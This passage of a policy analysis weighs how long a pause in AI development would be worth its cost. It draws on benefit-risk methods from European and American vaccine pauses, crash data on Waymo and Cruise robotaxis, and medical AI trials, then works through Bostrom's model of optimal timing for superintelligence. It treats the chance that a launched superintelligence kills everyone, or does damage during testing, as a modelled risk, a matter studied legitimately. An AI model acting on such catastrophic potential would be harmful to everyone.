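Gonzalez Dorta and colleagues later replaced the scenarios with what had happened across Europe by the end of 2021. They estimated that the vaccine had prevented about 87,000 hospital admissions and 14,000 deaths, while 503 clotting cases had been reported. If 30% of those patients died, the vaccine prevented more than 90 deaths for each one it caused.

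The study concludes that the benefits outweighed the risks in every age group, but this is less clear for young adults. For people in their twenties, it reports about 1,200 hospital admissions and 12 deaths prevented, against 39 clotting cases. At the same 30% fatality rate, the clots would have killed about 12 people, as many as the vaccine saved. The paper labels the benefit figures as rates per 100,000, but they make sense only as totals.

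### The Pfizer vaccine for children aged 5 to 11

In October 2021 the FDA had to decide whether to authorize the Pfizer vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. The main worry was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Education Week (2021) reported that two doses of this type of vaccine raise the risk for adolescents, particularly boys.

The clinical trial was too small to measure the risk of myocarditis. None of the 3,109 vaccinated children developed it, but only 0.3 cases would be expected in a trial of that size at the rate the agency later assumed, 106 extra cases per million. The agency therefore used the rate for 12- to 15-year-olds from an insurance database. That rate was probably too high for the younger children, because the older ones had received three times the dose.

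The FDA set out its analysis in a briefing document for its advisers. In the first scenario, it held infection rates constant for six months at their level in the week of 11 September 2021, and assumed the vaccine was 70% effective against infection and 80% effective against hospital admission. Each of the other scenarios changed one of these assumptions.

| Scenario | Covid-19 admissions prevented, all children | Myocarditis admissions caused, all children | Covid-19 admissions prevented, boys | Myocarditis admissions caused, boys |
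|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. September infection rate | 192 | 58 | 203 | 98 |
| 2. Peak of the summer wave | 250 | 58 | 250 | 98 |
| 3. Lowest rate, June 2021 | 21 | 58 | 21 | 98 |
| 4. More effective vaccine | 241 | 58 | 254 | 98 |
| 5. Covid-19 death rate three times as high | 192 | 58 | 203 | 98 |
| 6. Half as much myocarditis | 192 | 29 | 203 | 49 |

All figures are per million fully vaccinated children. The infection rate affected the result most, and only the third scenario reversed it. Assuming a more effective vaccine or half the myocarditis rate increased vaccination's existing advantage. The higher death rate raised the number of deaths prevented from one to three and left admissions unchanged.

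The agency did not report break-even points, but they can be calculated from the table because prevented admissions rise and fall with Covid-19 admissions in the population. For all children, benefits and harms are equal when Covid-19 admissions fall to 58/192, or 30%, of their September level. For boys the figure is 48%. The margin for boys is much narrower for intensive care, with 67 admissions prevented and 57 caused, so a fall of only 15% would reverse the comparison.

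The result also depends on the share of children with myocarditis who go to hospital. The briefing document implies 55%, but the agency's presenter used 87% at the advisers' meeting, according to Yang (2021), in *Benefits-Risks of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine for Ages 5 to 11 Years*. At 87%, the vaccine would cause about 92 admissions per million children instead of 58, and the break-even point would rise from 30% to 48% of the September level. The vaccine's benefits would still outweigh its risks in the first scenario.

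The agency argued that the benefits might outweigh the risks even at the lowest infection rate, because hospital admissions for Covid-19 are more serious than those for myocarditis after vaccination. The median stay was six days for Covid-19 and one day for myocarditis. Multiplying these by the admissions in the third scenario gives roughly 126 hospital days prevented and 58 caused, so the benefits again exceed the risks. For boys, the figures are 126 days prevented and 98 caused, or 156 caused if 87% of myocarditis cases go to hospital. Some of the myocarditis patients may have gone to hospital only as a precaution. Whether the comparison uses admissions or hospital days can therefore matter as much as the assumed infection rate.

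The advisers voted 17 to 0, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine (Smith, 2021, *How safe COVID vaccines are for kids under 12*).

Two agencies can get different answers from the same method if they measure the side effect differently. The FDA had already assessed the vaccine for people aged 16 to 29, in an analysis published by Funk, Yogurtcu and colleagues. In its worst-case scenario, myocarditis cases among 16- and 17-year-olds might outnumber the Covid-19 admissions and deaths prevented. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reached a more favorable result for young men. One key difference was that the CDC relied on reports to a national side-effect database, while the FDA used insurance claims, according to Citeline's *CDC Data More Positive on Myocarditis Benefit-Risk Than FDA’s Assessment*.

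### The European vaccine pauses

An oversight decision such as a vaccine pause can itself cause harm, because people who would have received a dose remain unprotected while officials investigate. From 11 March 2021, Denmark and several other European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of severe blood clots. Germany, France and Italy suspended it on 15 March and resumed using it on 19 March. Denmark never returned the vaccine to its national program.

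The large countries resumed vaccination because the European Medicines Agency had completed a first review. Its *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca benefits still outweigh the risks* (2021) found no increase in blood clots overall, but 25 cases of two rare types among about 20 million vaccinated people. The agency considered a link possible but unproven, and told doctors and patients which symptoms to watch for. In April it accepted that the vaccine was a plausible cause.

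It is hard to say how much the suspensions contributed to this discovery. EMA recognized the link after most of the large countries had resumed vaccination. Britain never paused, yet its doctors published some of the first case reports. A pause might still have been useful by giving officials time to warn doctors. Brazete and colleagues note that patients with these clots should not receive heparin, a common clot treatment, so a doctor who did not know about the condition could have made it worse.

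The British charts allow a rough estimate of the effects of a four-day pause. For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented 141 intensive-care admissions per million people over 16 weeks at the March infection rate. If that benefit was spread evenly over the period, delaying a million vaccinations by four days would lead to about five more admissions. It would prevent at most two clotting cases, and none if everyone later received the same vaccine. For a million people in their twenties, the delay would lead to about 0.3 more admissions and prevent up to 11 clotting cases.

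By this estimate, a pause for young adults alone would have been better than a pause for everyone. However, officials did not yet have reliable data on risk by age in mid-March, and the estimate does not count infections that unvaccinated people passed on.

Faranda and colleagues (2021) reported a much larger estimate in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*. They simulated the epidemics in Italy and France with and without the AstraZeneca vaccine, and found that stopping it completely would have led to about 9,000 ± 3,000 additional deaths in Italy and 1,200 ± 400 in France. Italy's toll was higher because its epidemic was growing, while France's was roughly stable, with each infected person infecting about one other.

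These figures describe a complete halt, so they do not measure the harm of the actual suspensions. A pause of a few days delays most doses instead of canceling them. *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events*, a review article, reports that deaths from interrupting vaccination in the two countries would far exceed deaths from clots, even under the worst assumptions about side effects. That may be right for a long halt covering all ages, but the French model suggests it was wrong for young adults who could soon get another vaccine.

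### The American pause and the question of trust

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of similar clots. The FDA lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning to the product information. By then, doctors at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, a rate of 7 per million doses. The rate was 0.9 per million in women aged 50 and over, and there were no confirmed cases in men.

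The investigation found more than twice as many cases as officials had known about and identified the group most at risk. Some of those reports would presumably have come in without a pause, but the publicity probably prompted doctors to look for the condition.

The vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks for younger women. Per million doses, it would prevent 297 hospital admissions, 56 intensive-care admissions and six deaths from Covid-19, compared with seven clotting cases, according to the same review article. But a loss of confidence after a pause could do as much harm as the pause prevented. If the pause and the warning that followed prevented all seven clotting cases, which is more than anyone could expect, and 2.4% of these women then refused every vaccine, the additional hospital admissions would equal the clotting cases prevented. Counting only intensive-care admissions, the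 figure would be 12.5%. Women who switched to one of the two other vaccines available in the United States would not add to the loss.

Whether the pauses reduced trust is uncertain. A pause may frighten people, or it may reassure them that officials take side effects seriously. Tran Kiem and colleagues observed that French residents were increasingly reluctant to take the AstraZeneca vaccine, and that its use leveled off in May and June while the use of other vaccines rose. But by then people knew that the clots were real, and France was reserving the vaccine for those aged 55 and over. Both would have reduced demand even without a pause. To isolate the effect of a pause, researchers would need to compare places that paused with similar places that received the same news and kept vaccinating.

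### What the method needs and what it leaves out

The method requires a measured rate for each outcome. European regulators could estimate the clotting risk because tens of millions of people had received the vaccine and doctors were reporting cases. The FDA had no such rate for young children and had to use one from another group. There is no measured rate for catastrophic AI risks either.

To calculate a rate, analysts also need to know how many people were vaccinated, and they must get that number from another source because a database of side effects records only the people who fell ill. EMA wanted to report the clotting risk separately for men and women, but only some countries had supplied vaccination data by sex. It may therefore have missed a difference in risk between the sexes, since all the confirmed Johnson & Johnson cases in the American data were in women.

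The period covered by a benefit-risk assessment must be short enough for conditions to remain roughly stable. The EMA looked four months ahead and the FDA six. Both assumed a constant infection rate, although American hospital admissions among young children had risen about tenfold between June and September 2021. Yang listed this assumption among the analysis's major limitations, along with the possibility that new variants would make the vaccine less effective.

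Both agencies left out the infections that vaccinated people would no longer pass on, which understates the benefit. The FDA also omitted long-term effects of Covid-19 and myocarditis. The EMA did not account for differences in personal risk, so a nurse with asthma and a healthy person of the same age who works from home appear in the same row.

Some omissions concern values, so better data would not fix them. In a table, an injury from a vaccine counts the same as an equally serious injury from the virus. Many people object more strongly to the first, because healthy people take the vaccine to avoid a disease they may never catch. The table also does not settle whether young adults should take a risk to protect older people.

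Finally, the FDA gives no probabilities for its six scenarios. Five of them favor vaccination, but that count means little because the agency chose which scenarios to include and could have added five more with low infection rates. The analysis doesn't estimate how likely Covid-19 admissions were to fall below 30% of their September level and stay there, which matters more than the count. Gonzalez Dorta and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each possible value and running the model thousands of times. This produces a range of outcomes with a likelihood for each, but the results are only as good as the probabilities the analyst chooses.

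## What does delay cost where AI's benefits can be measured?

Researchers can estimate the harm a delay would do in two uses of AI, driverless cars and cancer screening, because they can count the people who benefit. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, probably prevents several hundred injury crashes a year at its present size, so a year without its cars would probably mean several hundred more of them. The benefits in medicine are less certain, and regulatory review is often not the slowest step.

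### RAND's scenarios for driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, asked how safe driverless cars should be before consumers may use them. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In simplified form, their model works like this:

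lives saved in a year = D × a × g

D is the number of road deaths there would be without driverless cars, a is the share of all miles that driverless cars drive, and g is how much safer they are. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the full model, which also allows total travel to grow, ordinary cars to become safer and owners to upgrade older driverless cars.

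About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 10% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 370 lives a year. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Most of the benefit therefore arrives decades after the cars go on sale.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios its researchers ran. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive only in 2040. People adopt them faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save lives over the long term in any scenario, and at best it made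 little difference.

This result follows because the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so they save lives from the first day. Waiting can save more lives only if the cars then spread or improve much faster. In practice, a regulator doesn't know g in advance, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure it. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a cautious start would. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

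RAND paid for the report from gifts and its own income. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and RAND says he had no influence on the report.

Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, largely because the technology was not ready. This doesn't refute the model, which was not a forecast, but the difference of 520,000 lives between the two scenarios should not be quoted as a measurement of lives lost to regulation.

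### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

Researchers can now estimate the effect of delaying driverless cars from crash records instead of assumptions. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

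| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo also found 82% fewer injury crashes in the edition covering 170.7 million miles through December 2025. The June totals imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. The 95% confidence intervals for these reductions are roughly 79–85% for injury crashes and 85–99% for serious ones, allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because human drivers would have had only about three at the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

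Waymo paid for this analysis and did it itself, although it published the method in peer-reviewed papers and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did an independent check in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until 2025, federal rules made driverless-car companies report even very minor crashes, so the study counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

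These results weaken the assumption by RAND's Kalra and Groves that driverless cars could not plausibly become much safer without widespread use. Waymo's cars had two-thirds fewer crashes after 50 million miles, a small fraction of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. A strict safety threshold would therefore have led to fewer extra deaths than the RAND examples suggest, at least for taxis that stay within a few cities.

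The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both may be right, because they cover different years and count different types of crashes. But human drivers in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, and the city accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes Waymo says it has prevented. If the true reduction in San Francisco were 35%, the total prevented would fall to about 540.

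*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and included a separate comparison with newer cars. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

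About half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody inside to hurt, which complicates the injury figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared 167 of the more serious driverless crashes, from several operators, with crashes by human drivers. Of the driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. Leaving out empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They affect how much harm each crash does rather than how often the cars crash. Airbag deployments, which should depend less on whether anyone is inside, are also down by 82%.

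A New York group, Impact NYC, has claimed that Waymo's cars have significantly more serious crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says this is wrong, and he is probably right. By Waymo's count, its cars have about 1.1 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, about the same as the American rate for deaths alone. New York's professional drivers would have to be extraordinarily safe to have a lower rate.

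### What a year's delay would cost

Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. At the rates in the table, they prevent 200 × (3.77 − 0.67) = 620 injury crashes a year, of which about 40 would have killed or seriously injured someone. A one-year halt at the present fleet size would allow those crashes to happen. The estimate changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Injury crashes | Serious or fatal crashes |
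|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures | 620 | 40 |
| Safety gain half as large | 310 | 20 |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 380 | 40 |
| Only half of Waymo's miles replace human driving | 240 | 19 |

The last row matters because robotaxis drive empty between customers, unlike private cars, and because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

A halt could still be worthwhile if it made the cars safer. Waymo's cars have about 134 injury crashes a year at this mileage, including those that other drivers cause. Even if a year-long review found a way to prevent all of them, it would take about four and a half years to make up for the 620 extra crashes during the halt. If the cars' safety advantage were half as large, they would have about 444 injury crashes a year, and a review that prevented all of those would make up for the 310 extra crashes in about eight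 months. A review can therefore do more good when a system is less safe. This calculation leaves out a fault or cyberattack that strikes the whole fleet at once, whose risk can't be estimated from past crash rates.

If the halt also set back the fleet's growth by a year, it would do more harm. The total number of crashes prevented by any later date would be lower by the number that the fleet, without the halt, would have prevented in the year before that date.

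### Permits, bans and the Cruise suspension

American states differ widely in how they regulate driverless cars. Arizona lets a company start operating once it certifies that its cars meet a few conditions, while California requires separate permits for testing, for testing without a driver and for carrying paying passengers. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022. Permits may explain part of that two-year gap, but San Francisco is also a harder place to drive. By July 2026 anyone could order a driverless Waymo car in more than ten cities, so state rules had not stopped the company from growing quickly.

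Outright bans do more harm. New York State has required a human driver, so when Waymo won permission to test in New York City in August 2025, it had to keep a specialist behind the wheel. After several accidents that killed animals, San Francisco Supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove about 29 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace and at Waymo's local crash rates, a ban there would cause about 95 more injury crashes a year.

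The clearest case of a suspension is that of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to update their software. It later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

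The suspension removed a fault that could have caused a car to drag someone else. Whether it prevented more injuries than it caused depends on Cruise's crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but it could not calculate a rate because companies don't have to report their mileage.

Suppose Cruise would have driven a million miles a month. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers covering that distance in San Francisco would have about 80 injury crashes a year. If Cruise's cars had half as many, a year's suspension caused about 40 injury crashes, and if they had 50% more, it prevented about 40. Nobody outside the company could tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers, and so whether the suspension prevented crashes or caused them.

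California had good reason to act under that uncertainty, because a regulator needs reports it can trust to learn whether a company's cars are safe. The state also limited the harm from delay by suspending only one company. Waymo kept operating and later expanded, so the crash did not cause the industry-wide halt that Kalra had feared. A rule requiring every company to publish its mileage would burden companies little and make the next decision easier.

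### Medical AI

Most companies that sell diagnostic AI in the United States use the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which they show that a product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them this way. Companies usually test the software on stored scans and rarely have to show that patients live longer or suffer less. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, and the whole process takes roughly five months. It often takes about a year if there is no similar product already on sale.

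In the EU, a "notified body", usually a private certifier approved by a national government, checks most medical AI software. The check often takes more than a year. The FDA now lets a company agree with it on certain updates in advance, which partly solves the problem of reviewing a product that keeps changing.

Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In AI-supported screening, software scored each X-ray for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one radiologist read the rest. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

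Some cancers found by screening would never have made the patient ill, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure and may be better, but it has not measured deaths.

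If a country that screens a million women a year adopted the software six months late, screening would find about 700 fewer cancers during the delay, and about 105 more women would develop cancer between screenings. Given the uncertainty in the trial, the second figure could be anything from 310 more women to 160 fewer.

Device review probably caused little of the delay in this case. The FDA cleared an earlier version of the software in 2018, more than two years before the trial began and about seven years before researchers published the results on cancers diagnosed between screenings. Hospitals that waited for those results waited for evidence the FDA had not required.

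A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen without outside review. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sold the tool to hundreds of American hospitals without FDA review. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on about 27,700 patients at their hospital. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and set off alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the tool.

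The Michigan study did not measure whether any patient was worse off. Still, a mandatory test at a few hospitals that had not helped develop the tool would probably have exposed the weakness. A few months' delay would have done patients little harm because the tool found few cases that doctors had missed.

The FDA sometimes approves products that don't help. In 1998 it approved an earlier kind of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics came to use it. A 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that radiologists detected no more cancers with the software than without it. A short review of test results can show that software works on stored scans, but not that patients benefit.

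### How far this evidence applies to general-purpose models

The laws and bills on frontier AI would generally not cover Waymo's driving software or a breast-screening tool. Anyone who cites the lives these systems save as an argument against a frontier pause therefore has to show that the pause would affect such systems. It might do so indirectly, if developers of specialized systems build on frontier models. Arguments about cures from future, far more capable AI rest on forecasts rather than crash records or trials.

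The benefits of a general-purpose model are also much harder to add up. Waymo's cars have one main use, and their record per mile can be compared with that of human drivers. A chatbot may help one person recognize a stroke, another write software and a third commit fraud, and these results have no common unit.

Jang's crash study is itself an example, since he used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models, to classify thousands of crash reports. If a review had delayed the model, the study might have appeared later, and any effect on road safety would have been too small and indirect to measure. Thousands of such losses could still be large in total.

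But Jang could probably have used an earlier model and accepted some more errors. When a review delays a new general-purpose model, people can usually still use the old one and its competitors, so they lose only the improvement. When a state suspends a robotaxi service, passengers may have to go back to human drivers. How much people lose when a frontier model is delayed therefore depends on how much better it is than what they can already use, and they would lose more from an order that also withdraws existing models than from one that only delays the next release.

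## How long a pause in AI development would be worth its delay?

A pause in AI development is worth continuing as long as each extra month does more good by lowering the risk of catastrophe than it does harm through delay. Researchers can't work out how long that is from crash records or screening trials, because the largest benefits and dangers depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models instead. In these models, the best delay ranges from nothing to several decades, depending mostly on how fast safety research makes AI safer and whether people who haven't been born yet count.

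The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about human extinction, presents the most detailed model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when the people alive today should want a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to be launched. He assumes that launching one would either kill everyone or let medicine reverse aging.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. With it, he assumes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

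(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

A 3% chance of living 1,400 years works out to 42 years on average, slightly more than a guaranteed 40. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the break-even risk for life expectancy alone, not a risk he recommends taking. It leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also argues that nobody controls the launch date, that trying to change it would have other effects, and that a pause could go wrong in many ways. A government therefore can't decide what to do just by working out the best date in theory.

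The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's equations is 44%. It is lower because the danger of dying is immediate, while most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for almost nothing.

### When another year's wait pays

Developers could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom describes these deaths with two hazard rates, the chance that a person dies in a given year: m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. Waiting another year raises life expectancy if:

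fall in p during the year > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The first term on the right is the share of people who would die during the year but whom a launch would have saved. It includes 1 − p because a launch that goes wrong saves nobody. The m₁ term is a small credit for the year people live through while they wait.

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a 20% risk of catastrophe, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points. A year's wait is therefore worthwhile if it would lower the risk from 20% to about 18% or less.

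Bostrom's own formula for the best launch date, in his Appendix A, agrees with this rule. He assumes that safety work lowers the risk at a steady proportional rate r from its starting value p₀. The best delay is then:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly fall in risk, rp, drops to m₀(1 − p) − m₁. If the starting risk is 20%, waiting at all is worthwhile only if the risk falls by at least about 9% of its value each year.

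The table, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delays for several combinations. A yearly reduction of 10% means a 20% risk falls to 18% after a year.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
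| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the top row is a correction. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years there, which does not fit his formula.

A short wait is best when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. People die during the delay, so a long one isn't worthwhile if research barely lowers the risk, and isn't needed if research lowers it quickly. Long delays are best when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

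Faster research also lowers the risk that remains at the best time to launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%, provided it started higher. At 50% a year, that figure is about 3%. Nobody has measured the true rate, and experts disagree widely about the starting risk, so a government can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

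### Do people die as fast as the model assumes?

The constant hazard rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people. A hazard rate of 1/40 would mean 205 million deaths a year. The average person has roughly 40 years left, but deaths are not spread evenly over time because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

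At the actual death rate, the fall in risk needed to justify a year's wait drops from 1.9 percentage points to about 0.5. A launch with a 20% risk would save about 50 million of the 62 million people who would otherwise die that year. Cutting the risk to all 8.2 billion people by 0.6 points would save about the same number on average. Counting the year people live while waiting as a benefit lowers the required cut to 0.5 points.

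This correction can change the decision. If the risk is 20% and research reduces it by 5% a year, developers in Bostrom's model should launch immediately. At the actual death rate, waiting would be worthwhile for at least five years, provided the death rate stayed below 1%. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

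Under the same rule, a 90-day halt, the length of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, would have to lower a 20% risk by only about 0.5 percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, or 0.13 at the actual one, to be worth the delay. This assumes that the halt delays the launch by 90 days and that safety researchers can keep working, which they may not be able to do if the order bars them from using the model.

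### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom also tests several other assumptions, including a 3% discount rate, which usually favors a longer wait. It raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and from zero to 29 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year.

He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. Waiting would then mean missing better years as well as risking death, so the 2.6-year delay falls to zero. But even an enormous improvement wouldn't always justify an immediate launch, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

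The table shows how many percentage points a 20% risk would have to fall during a year's wait to satisfy the rule in each of these cases.

| Assumptions | Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Actual death rate (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 3% discount rate | 1.3 | None |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 2.9 | 1.5 |

"None" means that waiting a year would be worthwhile even if AI became no safer in that time. Once the long life that AI could provide is discounted, too few people die in a year to justify taking a 20% risk immediately.

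Most people are also more cautious about their lives than a calculation of averages implies. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom includes a moderate amount of this caution, based on studies of how people value extra years of life. With the discount rate and the better life still included, the best delay for a 20% risk and a 10% yearly reduction rises again, from zero to 1.1 years.

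The right delay also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a launch is supposed to bring, so waiting a year barely reduces their life expectancy, and nearly any reduction in risk justifies it. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year, roughly that of an American aged 80, should want the risk to fall by 3.9 percentage points before agreeing to wait. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. But an average across ages hides a serious conflict of interest between young and old, as it did with the AstraZeneca vaccine.

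### Pausing after the system exists

In the models so far, developers could launch a superintelligence at any time and safety research proceeds at a constant speed. Bostrom's more realistic version separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work.

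He assumes the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Together, the first two stages cut the risk by almost half in 1.3 years. The table shows the best pause in three of his eight scenarios, all with 5% yearly progress before the system exists. They include the 3% discount rate, the better life and the moderate caution. The starting risk is the risk of launching today if that were possible.

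| When the system becomes available | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. The table is therefore not independent evidence that a pause should last about a year. If the fast stage lasted three years instead of one, many of the best pauses would be longer.

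When Bostrom also lets developers choose how quickly to build the system, it is often best to build it sooner and then pause. If the system would otherwise arrive in ten years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, halting development now, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, uses up time that would improve safety more after the system is built.

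That advice holds only if the system is harmless until its developers decide to launch it. The OpenAI hack gives reason to question that assumption. If a superintelligence could also do damage during testing, some of the risk comes from building it, and a pause that starts afterwards is too late to prevent that risk. Bostrom recognizes that there may be no single moment of launch, but he does not model the danger the system itself poses during the pause.

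A developer that leads its rivals can pause until they catch up without falling behind. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself, but he puts the leading company's advantage at only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need cooperation between companies or a government order.

The death rate could also change during the pause. If almost-superintelligent systems helped people make weapons and the death rate doubled, the best pause would shorten from 9.4 months to 3.6, assuming the system arrives in five years and the starting risk is 20%. If medicine instead cut the death rate to 1/1,400 a year, the best pause under the same assumptions would lengthen from 9.4 months to 1.3 years. At a starting risk of 80%, it would lengthen from 2.2 years to 7.4. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, the 7.4 years would become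 22.

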